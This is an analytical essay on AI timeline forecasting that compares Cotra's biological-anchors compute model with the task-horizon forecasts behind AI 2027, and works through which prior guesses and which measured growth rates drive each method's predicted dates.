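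Yudkowsky also doubted the bound, because it assumes that the architecture can reach human-level intelligence. He expected GPT-3's design, scaled up to brain size, to level off at about the ability he expected of GPT-4. Karnofsky thought that something close to that design probably could reach human level with decades of further work. Language models have since improved greatly through scaling and new training methods. This favours Karnofsky's view, though less clearly than if scaling alone had produced the gains.

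Yudkowsky also suspected that the date in Cotra's 2020 report had come before the model. He cited Platt's Law, the joke that every forecast puts strong AI thirty years away, and wondered which adjustable inputs had let the model produce a date so close to 2050. Karnofsky answered that his own median was forty years away, and that several people he knew had read the same report and put theirs at fifteen years or less. This spread is a fair defence against Platt's Law, but it also supports the charge that the forecast depends mostly on prior guesses, because readers with the same model and data ended up at least 25 years apart.

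### Did anyone test the model on the past?

Cotra used scaling trends in machine learning to set the constants in her neural-network formula, and she ruled out the lowest compute requirements because earlier systems had not transformed the world. But no past result tested the compute threshold itself, and Yudkowsky argued that her treatment of algorithmic progress gives wrong results when applied to the past.

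If better algorithms halve the compute requirement every two to three years, algorithms became roughly fifty times as efficient between 2006 and 2021. Researchers using 2006 methods should then have been able to match the AI of 2021 with fifty times as much computing power as it used. Yudkowsky considered this absurd, since in 2006 researchers were only beginning to learn how to train networks of more than a few layers.

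*Biological Anchors* collects replies to his essay, including one from Mark Xu, who suggested that each algorithm has a range over which extra compute improves it, beyond which returns fall steeply. In his model, new algorithms improve efficiency somewhat but mostly extend that range. Researchers tend to find suitable algorithms soon after the compute arrives, so a trend in compute can still predict performance even though old methods with more compute would fail.

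Paul Christiano, an AI researcher who advised Cotra and is married to her, studied the same question in chess by comparing Fritz, which won the 1995 computer chess championship, with a modern program. Modern software would have let a team win that championship with about fifty times less compute, and modern hardware with well over a thousand times less. Hardware mattered more for reaching 1995 performance, but software mattered far more for reaching 2015 performance because nobody could scale the old programs up to that level.

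The measured pace of algorithmic progress depends heavily on the level of performance a researcher holds fixed. Cotra's main figure came from the AlexNet study, which held fixed a level that was easy to reach by 2020. The chess comparison, which came a year after her report, suggested that such measurements could greatly underestimate progress on the hardest tasks.

### Is it only Moore's law?

nostalgebraist made a narrower charge. As Alexander paraphrases it in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, Cotra's model was a wrapper for the assumption that Moore's law, the long-running fall in the price of computation, would continue indefinitely. With enough cheap computation, a developer can afford even a rerun of evolution.

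This criticism holds for forecasts to the end of the century but is weaker for the next two decades. nostalgebraist calculates that if hardware never got cheaper than in 2020, the model's probability of transformative AI by 2100 would fall from 78% to 34%. Under Cotra's inputs, however, cheaper hardware initially contributes less than a third of the yearly growth in effective compute (0.12 of 0.39 orders of magnitude), and spending and algorithms contribute the rest. Hardware's share reaches about half only after the early 2040s, when spending hits its ceiling.

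Alexander never fully understood the objection. Many forecasts assume that a trend will not break, he says, and a model can still be useful within that assumption. He thinks nostalgebraist was right more generally that a complicated model can depend on one or two numbers, and that several of Cotra's numbers were loose guesses. nostalgebraist had also briefly mentioned algorithmic progress as a second reason for caution.

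### Changing the guesses

Cotra published a spreadsheet and a program that let readers replace her numbers, so anyone who thinks her opinions decide the result can check by entering different ones. Alexander did this in 2022. He gave the genome anchor no weight and the other five 20% each, cut the spending ceiling from 1% of GDP to 0.1%, and assumed slower economic growth, a slower fall in hardware prices and faster algorithmic progress. The median moved from 2052 to about 2065, which he described as not doing much. A 13-year shift would be a large change today, when most forecasts fall between the late 2020s and the 2040s.

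Other people have kept Cotra's framework and dropped the anchors. Kokotajlo, for example, praised her model but used his own probabilities for how many more orders of magnitude of compute AGI would need. The defence therefore works for the framework, which people can use without accepting the brain comparisons, but the inputs are still a matter of judgement. Stating a guess openly makes it easier to criticise, though a reader who rejects it usually has only another guess to replace it with.

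Alexander's 2026 essay makes the stronger claim that the high and low anchors cancel out, so the model's estimates "barely change" if we keep only the central anchor, a brain-sized network with a horizon of hours to days. "Barely" understates the difference, since the rough calculation for the medium-horizon anchor gives about 2044, eight years before the model's median of 2052. Still, reweighting the anchors alone could hardly have moved Cotra's median to around 2030, because that would have meant putting almost all the weight on the lifetime and short-horizon anchors.

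Repeating the calculation for each anchor shows how much the growth rates matter. The first column of dates uses Cotra's growth rates. The second starts from about 10^29 effective FLOP in 2026 and uses Epoch's figure of 10.7-fold growth a year.

| Anchor (median requirement) | Date with Cotra's growth | Date with Epoch's growth |
|---|---|---|
| Lifetime (10^28 FLOP) | 2027 | 2025 |
| Short-horizon (10^31) | 2035 | 2028 |
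| Genome (3 × 10^33) | 2041 | 2030 |
| Medium-horizon (3 × 10^34) | 2044 | 2031 |
| Long-horizon (10^38) | Late 2050s | 2035 |
| Evolution (10^41) | About 2070 | 2038 |

Switching from the short-horizon to the long-horizon anchor delays the forecast by more than twenty years at Cotra's growth rates and by seven at Epoch's. The dates in the second column assume that growth continues at the recent pace. That is unlikely for more than a few years, so the later dates are probably too early. Even so, faster growth makes the medium-horizon date about thirteen years earlier, which is most of the gap between Cotra's median and current forecasts.

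### The error in algorithmic progress

Alexander attributes most of this to the estimated rate of algorithmic progress, since Cotra and Davidson came close on spending and the price of computation. He says correcting that rate alone would have brought the forecast very close to today's.

The arithmetic supports him if algorithms can keep improving. With Cotra's figures for spending and prices and a threefold annual gain from algorithms, the medium-horizon anchor's date moves from 2044 to 2032. However, Cotra limited algorithmic progress for this anchor to about three OOMs beyond the 2020 level, and a threefold annual gain would reach that limit by 2026. After that, only higher spending and cheaper hardware could close the gap, which would take until about 2043.

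With the limit in place, a much better measurement of algorithmic progress would have moved this anchor's date by about a year. In this part of the model a prior did override the data, but it was a prior about how far algorithms could improve, not about brains. Cotra was open about how little work she had done on the whole component, and she expected many readers to want to change her assumptions.

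Marius Hobbhahn of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, quoted in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, called Cotra's model overconfident because it treats the halving times of compute prices and of algorithmic requirements as single fixed values. He thought they should be probability distributions that change over time. Cotra's anchors had wide distributions, so her forecast looked very uncertain, but the uncertainty covered only the compute threshold.

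Allowing for the possibility of faster growth can noticeably raise the chance of an early date. Suppose the model gives a 12% chance of transformative AI by 2033 at Cotra's growth rate and a 50% chance at the faster rate Epoch later measured. A forecaster who is certain of the slower rate gets 12%. If she instead gives the faster rate a one-in-five chance, she gets 0.8 × 12% + 0.2 × 50%, or about 20%. That is an increase of more than half, although she still thinks the slower rate is far more likely.

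Cotra's model gave less than a 10% chance to a date as early as the current median forecast. Alexander suggests that if Cotra had used distributions for the growth rates, she would have done a formal sensitivity analysis, which would have shown that algorithmic progress was crucial. Hobbhahn, with two more years of data, guessed correctly that algorithms would improve faster than Cotra had assumed. His version of the model, in which he also changed the anchors' weights and the comparison with the brain, had a median of 2036.

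### What does "with 2020 algorithms" mean?

In *Open Thread 422*, Alexander relays a point from a reader, David Schneider-Joseph, about how Cotra estimated an AI's efficiency relative to a brain's. Cotra drew on comparisons of human inventions with their natural counterparts, such as dialysis machines with kidneys and solar panels with leaves. These suggested that AI would be about 2.5 orders of magnitude less efficient, give or take one. But most of the comparisons have nothing to do with the state of machine learning in 2020, and they would have given much the same answer twenty years earlier or later.

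Cotra subtracts algorithmic progress from the requirement starting in 2020. If the same comparisons would have produced the same requirement in 2000, she could just as well have started subtracting then. If progress halves the requirement every 2.5 years, the extra twenty years would lower it by 2.4 OOMs and bring the date forward by about six years. If progress cuts it threefold each year, they would lower it by more than nine OOMs.

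The problem is smaller for the number Cotra finally used, because she also compared AI systems of the time with animals of similar computing capacity, such as DeepMind's StarCraft program with a honeybee, and that comparison reflects the algorithms of its date. She settled on a penalty of one order of magnitude, equal to about two and a half years at her growth rate. But the threshold and the growth rate are still not separate inputs, because a forecaster who doesn't know which year's algorithms an estimate describes can't know how much progress to deduct from it.

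### The dispute of 2026

Alexander thinks Cotra's report got the hard parts right, including the importance of scale and the usefulness of effective compute as a measure, but that one bad parameter made its forecast date wrong. Critics of his essay thought he was too lenient about the method.

The critics objected first to the idea that the anchors cancel out. Averaging several estimates removes errors when each one measures the same quantity with its own noise. Cotra's anchors are competing theories of what it takes to produce intelligence, and most of them must be wrong. If the average lands near the central anchor, that is mainly because Cotra put similar weight on either side of it. The critics added that treating the computation of ancient nematodes as a serious candidate is a reason to distrust the procedure's more sensible-looking outputs too. This is a good objection to using the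 average as evidence, but it doesn't explain the error in the date, because the central anchor with correct growth rates gives a date in the early 2030s.

Critics and Alexander also disagree about whether anything has happened that Cotra's model can't represent. Since 2024, developers have improved AI by letting models think for longer before answering, which uses compute after training. One critic estimated that GPT-5 had at most about ten times the training compute of GPT-4, while each earlier generation had used about a hundred times as much as the last. On this view, the speedup came from something Cotra's model doesn't track, as Yudkowsky had warned. Alexander grants that the trend broke in 2024 but considers the break too small to matter over twelve orders of magnitude. Another commenter estimated that it gave about two years of progress almost for free, but that this would be hard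 to repeat because long thinking soon costs more than hiring people.

One commenter suggested that Cotra may have had an answer in mind before she built the model. If she had used a higher figure for algorithmic progress, the commenter argued, she might have adjusted something else until the date looked reasonable again. Her 2022 revision to 2040 moved the same way as opinion around her, and by her own account it came largely from thinking and conversation and less from events. Alexander answered that hardly any other study of algorithmic progress existed in 2020, so she had little freedom with that number, and that looking into it had made him less suspicious. The commenter replied that the 2022 revision showed she could have changed other numbers. Nobody can settle this from the published record, but it would be unfair to single out Cotra, since any forecaster whose inputs can vary by several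 orders of magnitude has the same freedom.

Yudkowsky expected AI earlier than Cotra did, and his supporters say that he therefore won on the only measure that counts. He declined to give probabilities for particular years, so we can score only the direction of his forecast. In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, Alexander describes Yudkowsky as arguing that either deep learning would pay off quickly or researchers would find something better before the 2050s, and so far the first has happened.

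### Guesses, data and the date

The same rough arithmetic shows how changing one of Cotra's inputs while holding the others fixed affects the medium-horizon anchor's date of 2044.

| Input | Where Cotra got it | Change | New date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feedback horizon | Judgement | Short or long instead of medium | 2035 or late 2050s |
| Inefficiency compared with the brain | Analogies and judgement | One OOM less | About 2042 |
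| Rate of algorithmic progress | Mainly one study, then shaded down | Threefold a year, no limit | 2032 |
| Same, with her limit of three OOMs | Judgement | Threefold a year | 2043 |
| Price of computation | Past trend, with an expected speedup | Halves every 3.5 years instead of 2.5 | About 2046 |
| Spending ceiling | Comparison with past megaprojects | 0.1% of GDP instead of 1% | About 2049 |

Cotra's compute threshold was a guess in 2020 and remains one, but that alone doesn't explain why her forecast was wrong. She based her figures for spending and prices on past trends, and those held up well. The error came from her figure for algorithmic progress, which was partly a measurement on an easy task and partly her own adjustments to it. Someone who shared all her views about brains, but measured algorithmic progress on harder tasks and set no limit on it, would have forecast the early 2030s.

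Better growth figures have also made the remaining guess matter more. When the forecast centred on the 2050s, moving some weight between the short-horizon and long-horizon anchors made little difference to anyone's plans. At Epoch's growth rates, those anchors give 2028 and 2035, and anyone planning for the next few years would need to know which is closer to correct.

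## Do task-horizon forecasts depend less on prior guesses?

Task-horizon forecasters can check their assumptions against measurements of new AI models within months, which Cotra could not do in 2020. Lifland and Jurkovic's 2025 model started from an 80% horizon of 15 minutes and assumed a doubling time of 4.5 months. Four months after they published it, OpenAI released GPT-5, whose 80% horizon was 26 minutes, or 0.8 doublings longer. That implies a doubling time of seven months counting from February, when the AI model with the 15-minute horizon was released, or about five counting from April, when the simulations began. Both are slower than Lifland and Jurkovic had assumed, and their next forecasting model used slower growth.

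The assumption of steady growth can be tested the same way. Extending METR's original trend, in which the task horizon doubles every seven months, from o3's 110 minutes gives about five hours for February 2026. METR measured about twelve hours for Claude Opus 4.6, although the lower end of its confidence interval was about five hours.

Forecasters can also compare a whole scenario with events. In August 2026 the AI Futures Project estimated that events were moving 70–90% as fast as in AI 2027, depending on which measures it included and how it combined them. At 75% of the scenario's pace, an Automated Coder would arrive in mid-2027, and at 60%, in early 2028. The comparison still depends on judgement, because the group had since lowered its estimate of how much AI was helping researchers when the scenario began.

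But the measurements cover only the present horizon and its recent growth. Forecasters still have to guess what horizon is required, what shape future growth will take, and how much to allow for the gap between test tasks and real work. The guess about the shape of growth can make one of the measurements almost irrelevant.

### When the starting horizon stops mattering

Suppose the next doubling takes T months and each later one takes a fixed fraction d of the time of the one before. Then n doublings take:

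months = T × (1 − d^n) ÷ (1 − d)

As n grows, d^n shrinks towards zero and the total time approaches T ÷ (1 − d). If the first doubling takes four months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before, d is 0.9 and the horizon becomes infinite after 4 ÷ 0.1, or 40 months.

| Doublings needed | Steady four-month doublings | Each doubling 10% shorter |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 20 months | 16 months |
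| 10 | 40 months | 26 months |
| 20 | 80 months | 35 months |
| 40 | 160 months | 39 months |
| Infinitely many | Never | 40 months |

The starting horizon and the required horizon affect the date only through n, the number of doublings between them. Going from 20 doublings to 40 multiplies the required horizon by about a million but delays the date by only four months.

In 2025 Peter Johnson, a reader who examined the code of the AI 2027 model, varied the starting horizon from 15 milliseconds to four hours in the superexponential runs, which had 45% of the weight in Lifland's forecast. By his reading, this millionfold change moved the results by perhaps hundredths of a standard deviation. With Lifland's median settings, the formula gives forecasts about eleven months apart for the shortest and longest starting horizons, before the model's AI speedup shortens the gap further. Under steady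 growth, the gap would be seven and a half years.

The full model was more sensitive to the starting horizon because it also included steady and slowing growth. A starting horizon of 15 nanoseconds moved its median to 2035, but the most likely date was still around the middle of 2026. Lifland at first defended the spread in the medians, then agreed that the model's behaviour at very short horizons was probably wrong. He said the model had in effect tied its assumptions about superexponential growth to the horizon of early 2025.

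The authors later answered that anyone who lowers the starting horizon should also lengthen the first doubling, because the difficulty of a doubling should depend on what the AI can already do. In the 40-month example, starting ten doublings lower would make the first doubling 11.5 months long, and the horizon would reach infinity after 115 months. Under this rule, the starting horizon matters again. An agent that is one doubling ahead of the trend brings the whole curve forward by four months, as it would under steady growth.

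That fixes the treatment of the starting horizon, but the forecast still depends on d, which comes mostly from judgement, whereas T comes from data. If the first doubling takes four months, the horizon becomes infinite after 27 months when d is 0.85, after 40 months when d is 0.9 and after 80 months when d is 0.95. If d is 1, the horizon never becomes infinite.

### titotal's critique

In June 2025 a computational physicist who blogs as titotal published a long criticism of the AI 2027 model after working through its code. The main target was the superexponential curve, which AI 2027 described in words without giving an equation. titotal derived one and entered the year 2030. The result was a complex number, because the formula breaks down after the date when the horizon reaches infinity. titotal accepted that a curve could be a useful approximation over a few years, but thought that one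 this strange needed strong evidence.

The evidence seemed weak to titotal. The model used a fixed shortening of 10% per doubling, with no uncertainty, although few of its numbers mattered more. One supporting argument, that companies now release models sooner after training than they used to, pointed the wrong way. If older models existed months before their release, the true gaps between models are longer than the release dates suggest, and progress was slower than it looks. Lifland agreed to remove the argument.

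Even the runs labelled exponential grew faster than exponentially, because the model added a speedup from AI research help to every run. Johnson objected to combining this speedup with a superexponential curve. He argued that AI help could by itself explain the faster growth since 2024, so that growth should not also count as evidence for a superexponential curve. Lifland considered them separate effects and kept both.

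titotal also ran the model backwards. It implied that AI progress in early 2025 was about two thirds faster than in 2022, when Jurkovic's own estimate of the help from AI was 3–30%. The superexponential curve also missed the horizons that METR had measured for earlier models. The cause was largely the coding error in how the speedup rises. With the error fixed, the superexponential curve fits the past much better, but the authors said this was partly luck, since they had never run the check before publishing.

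The "benchmarks and gaps" model had a different problem. It first needed a date when agents would match the best humans on METR's research tasks, a score of 1.5. The write-up presented a curve fitted to past scores, which relied on a guess that the highest score agents could ever reach was 2.0. A limit of 1.4 would have meant that agents never matched the best humans. But the simulation used each forecaster's own estimate of the date instead of the curve's. Lifland said the curve had informed those estimates, and he clarified the write-up.

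The most useful part of the critique is an exercise in curve fitting. titotal fitted two curves with three adjustable numbers each to METR's eleven data points. They fit about equally well, but by 2030 one gives an infinite horizon and the other a horizon of a few months. titotal then drew six curves, each with a plausible story about which data to trust, and noted when each would reach Jurkovic's requirement (a month and a half) and Lifland's (ten years):

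| Assumption about growth | Jurkovic's requirement | Lifland's requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Each doubling takes 20% less time | Mid-2026 | Mid-2026 |
| AI 2027 model's superexponential curve | Mid-2026 | End of 2026 |
| Steady growth at the 2024–2025 pace | Mid-2027 | Mid-2029 |
| Gentle acceleration, fitted to all the data | Mid-2029 | Mid-2031 |
| Steady growth at METR's long-run pace | 2031 | 2035 |
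| Growth that levels off at ten hours | Never | Never |

titotal endorsed none of these. By November 2026 the two fastest had failed, as no agent had an 80% horizon anywhere near a month and a half. New measurements can therefore eliminate some stories, but the ones that remain are still many years apart.

### The reply

The authors paid titotal and Johnson $500 each and replied at length in late 2025. They acknowledged the coding error and accepted several other points. These corrections, along with Johnson's points and some fixes of their own, moved Lifland's median in the horizon-extension model from August 2027 to November 2029. His probability of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to about 30%. They also apologised for a widely shared graph that showed a simplified illustrative curve instead of a run of the model.

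They liked the six curves and said that section would have fit on their own blog, but they disagreed with titotal about what followed from it. titotal thought that people were making life decisions based on "shoddy toy models" and should prefer plans that work under extreme uncertainty. Lifland replied that such decisions depend on a forecast anyway. Someone who goes to law school without thinking about AI is betting that it will not upend the profession soon, and an explicit model at least lets others criticize the bet.

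The authors moved further from titotal on superexponential growth and said they should have given it more than the original 45%. Lifland's estimates of how hard different doublings would be suggested that the model's curve steepens too early, and that most of the steepening should come at horizons of weeks to months. He kept the curve because he found no better one that was equally simple, and set d at 0.92. Past data had some influence on this value, since a d as low as 0.7 fits the earlier horizons badly.

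The new model dropped the fitted benchmark curve and came with a website where readers can change the inputs. titotal was reluctant to go through it, and complained in early 2026 that its developers had still not tested it against data, while METR's simple exponential had held up for nearly a year.

One critic raised an objection that applies to any forecast of this kind, arguing that intuition about unprecedented events has had too little feedback to justify a single median. On this view, a forecaster who cannot say why an input should be 40 and not 50 should run the calculation with both and report the resulting range. Lifland agreed that nobody can estimate the inputs precisely, but still published one distribution per forecaster.

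### How far each guess moves the date

In *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model*, Kokotajlo reported that his Automated Coder date moved from 2029 to 2034 when he made horizon growth exponential instead of superexponential. When he also used the recent four-month doubling time, the date was 2030. A reader got 2042 by making horizon growth exponential on the AI Futures Model's website, where the default horizon requirement was Lifland's, which was much longer than Kokotajlo's.

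Lifland made a similar comparison in an April 2026 reply on the AI Futures Project blog. Starting from Kokotajlo's inputs, he lengthened the present doubling time from 4 to 4.5 months, which moved the date from June to October 2028. He then raised the horizon requirement from one year to his own 125 years, which moved the date to December 2029. If the doubling time had stayed at 4.5 months, the second change would have delayed the date by about 31 months instead of 14.

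The 125-fold disagreement comes mostly from different views of what the job involves. Kokotajlo thinks an Automated Coder can be less reliable than Lifland requires, and that its tasks are shorter, partly because the two count work done by many people in parallel differently. He also thinks it only needs to handle tasks long enough for its horizon to keep ahead of the work, an argument Lifland said he did not fully understand. Lifland suspected that even with their inputs matched, they had "a pure vibes-level difference" about how soon coding agents will reach that level.

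The guesses about shape and requirement also depend on each other. In a discussion on the AI Futures Project blog, Kokotajlo granted that it was reasonable to assume exponential growth and a lower requirement. The table uses the formula to show how the two guesses combine. It starts from an 80% horizon of one hour and a first doubling of four months, and ignores changes in compute and AI help.

| Horizon requirement | Steady growth | Each doubling 8% shorter | Each doubling 15% shorter |
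|---|---|---|---|
| One work-month | 30 months | 23 months | 19 months |
| One work-year | 44 months | 30 months | 22 months |
| 125 work-years | 72 months | 39 months | 25 months |

A forecaster who assumes steady growth and a one-month requirement gets the same 30 months as one who assumes an 8% shortening and a one-year requirement. Their agreement would be little evidence that either was right. Every forecast in the table uses the same data, yet the dates vary by almost four and a half years.

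Lifland and Kokotajlo both then adjust their forecasts for possible errors in their model. Lifland had allowed extra time when using the AI 2027 model, and he thought the mistakes later found in it justified doing so. He saw less need for extra time with the new model, which its authors had tested more thoroughly, but in December 2025 he still added about a year and a half to his median and moved his 90th percentile from 2062 to 2085. Halstead made a similar adjustment in August 2026, cutting the model's 70% chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030 to 60%. Data don't determine the size of these adjustments, though past errors give some guidance.

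We can compare the unmeasured inputs of both methods by converting them into years. In the table, we assume for the compute-threshold models that effective compute grows 10.7-fold a year, which is Epoch's figure. For the horizon models, we assume that task horizons double steadily every four months unless the table notes otherwise.

| Unmeasured input | Range | Effect on the date | What could narrow it |
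|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra's choice of anchor | Short-horizon to long-horizon median | 6.8 years | Large training runs that fall short |
| Davidson's effective FLOP gap | One to eight OOMs | 6.8 years | Better estimates of the share of tasks AI can do |
| Horizon requirement | One month to 1,200 years | 4.6 years | Long-horizon agents that still can't replace coders |
| Same, with each doubling 8% shorter | One month to 1,200 years | 1.5 years | The same |
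| Shape of growth | Steady, or each doubling 8% shorter | 1.2 years for a one-year requirement, 2.7 for 125 years | Measurements over many more doublings |
| Gap between benchmarks and real work | None to 33-fold | 1.7 years | Companies' records of agents' work |

The range for the horizon requirement is Lifland's 2025 interval, which already allows for the gap to real work, so adding the effects of those two rows would count that gap twice. The requirement's 4.6-year range is about a third narrower than the range from Cotra's anchors. Changing the shape shifted Kokotajlo's forecast by five years, more than the table's figures, because his full model started with slower doublings and a longer horizon requirement.

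### Which guesses can data narrow?

The horizon requirement is much like a compute threshold, in that nobody can observe it directly until an Automated Coder exists, and each agent that falls short only rules out the lowest values. If agents reach a one-month horizon next year and companies still need their coders, Jurkovic's requirement will look too low, but nobody will be able to tell from that whether the true requirement is one year or 125. The milestone itself might also be hard to recognise because, as a reader pointed out to the AI Futures Project, no company really faces a choice between dismissing its engineers and giving up AI. The project's forecasters acknowledged the weakness and said the alternatives they had considered seemed worse.

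Better tools could also change the requirement even if the underlying model stays the same. METR tested most models with a simple, general-purpose program for running the agent. Another reader suggested that an agent might build its own system for splitting up a project and checking the pieces, and that building this system could require a much shorter horizon than doing the whole project unaided. One of the developers replied that METR had since tried other set-ups, including Claude Code, and was more confident in its results. He still thought lowering the requirement somewhat would be reasonable, but had not worked out by how much.

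Data can narrow the guess about the curve's shape, but probably only late. With a first doubling of four months, an 80% horizon grows from one hour to a 40-hour week in about 21 months if growth is steady, and in about 18 if each doubling takes 8% less time. After more than five doublings, the two curves are only three months apart, less than one doubling. METR's interval for Claude Opus 4.6 alone spanned almost four doublings. Faster growth could also come from AI helping with research, as Johnson objected. If the superexponential curve is right, a one-year horizon is only twelve months away once the horizon reaches 40 hours, so a forecaster who waited for clear evidence would have little warning.

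More measurements don't guarantee a narrower forecast either. When a reader asked whether another year of data should reduce the developers' uncertainty, one of them said that on average it should. But he added that the range might widen if progress turned out slower than expected, because compute and staff would then be growing more slowly by the time the milestone was near.

Data could reduce the guesswork about the gap between benchmark tasks and real work sooner than it could reduce the other guesses, because companies already record which tasks their agents finish. The AI Futures Project turned to coding uplift because the horizon method has "huge weaknesses". Using uplift could also replace part of the guess about what level of ability automation requires, though the present level would be less certain.

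Both kinds of forecast change when the data change and the prior guesses stay fixed, so neither is dominated by its priors. If the first doubling takes seven months instead of four, the one-year horizon in the 8% case is 52 months away instead of 30. Correcting Cotra's growth rates moved her central anchor by about thirteen years. The task-horizon method also uses the performance of each new agent, so it responds to a kind of evidence that the compute-threshold method does not use.

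How much task-horizon forecasts depend on prior guesses varies with the question. The forecast for when agents will manage a week's work on METR's tasks depends almost entirely on the measured slope, and choosing between the two curve shapes changes the date by about three months. To forecast when agents will replace a company's coders, the forecaster also has to guess what horizon that requires and how the curve will behave before reaching it. With the same data, changing those two guesses moved the answer from 19 months to 72. On that question, the criticism that biological anchors depend on prior guesses still partly applies to task-horizon forecasts.
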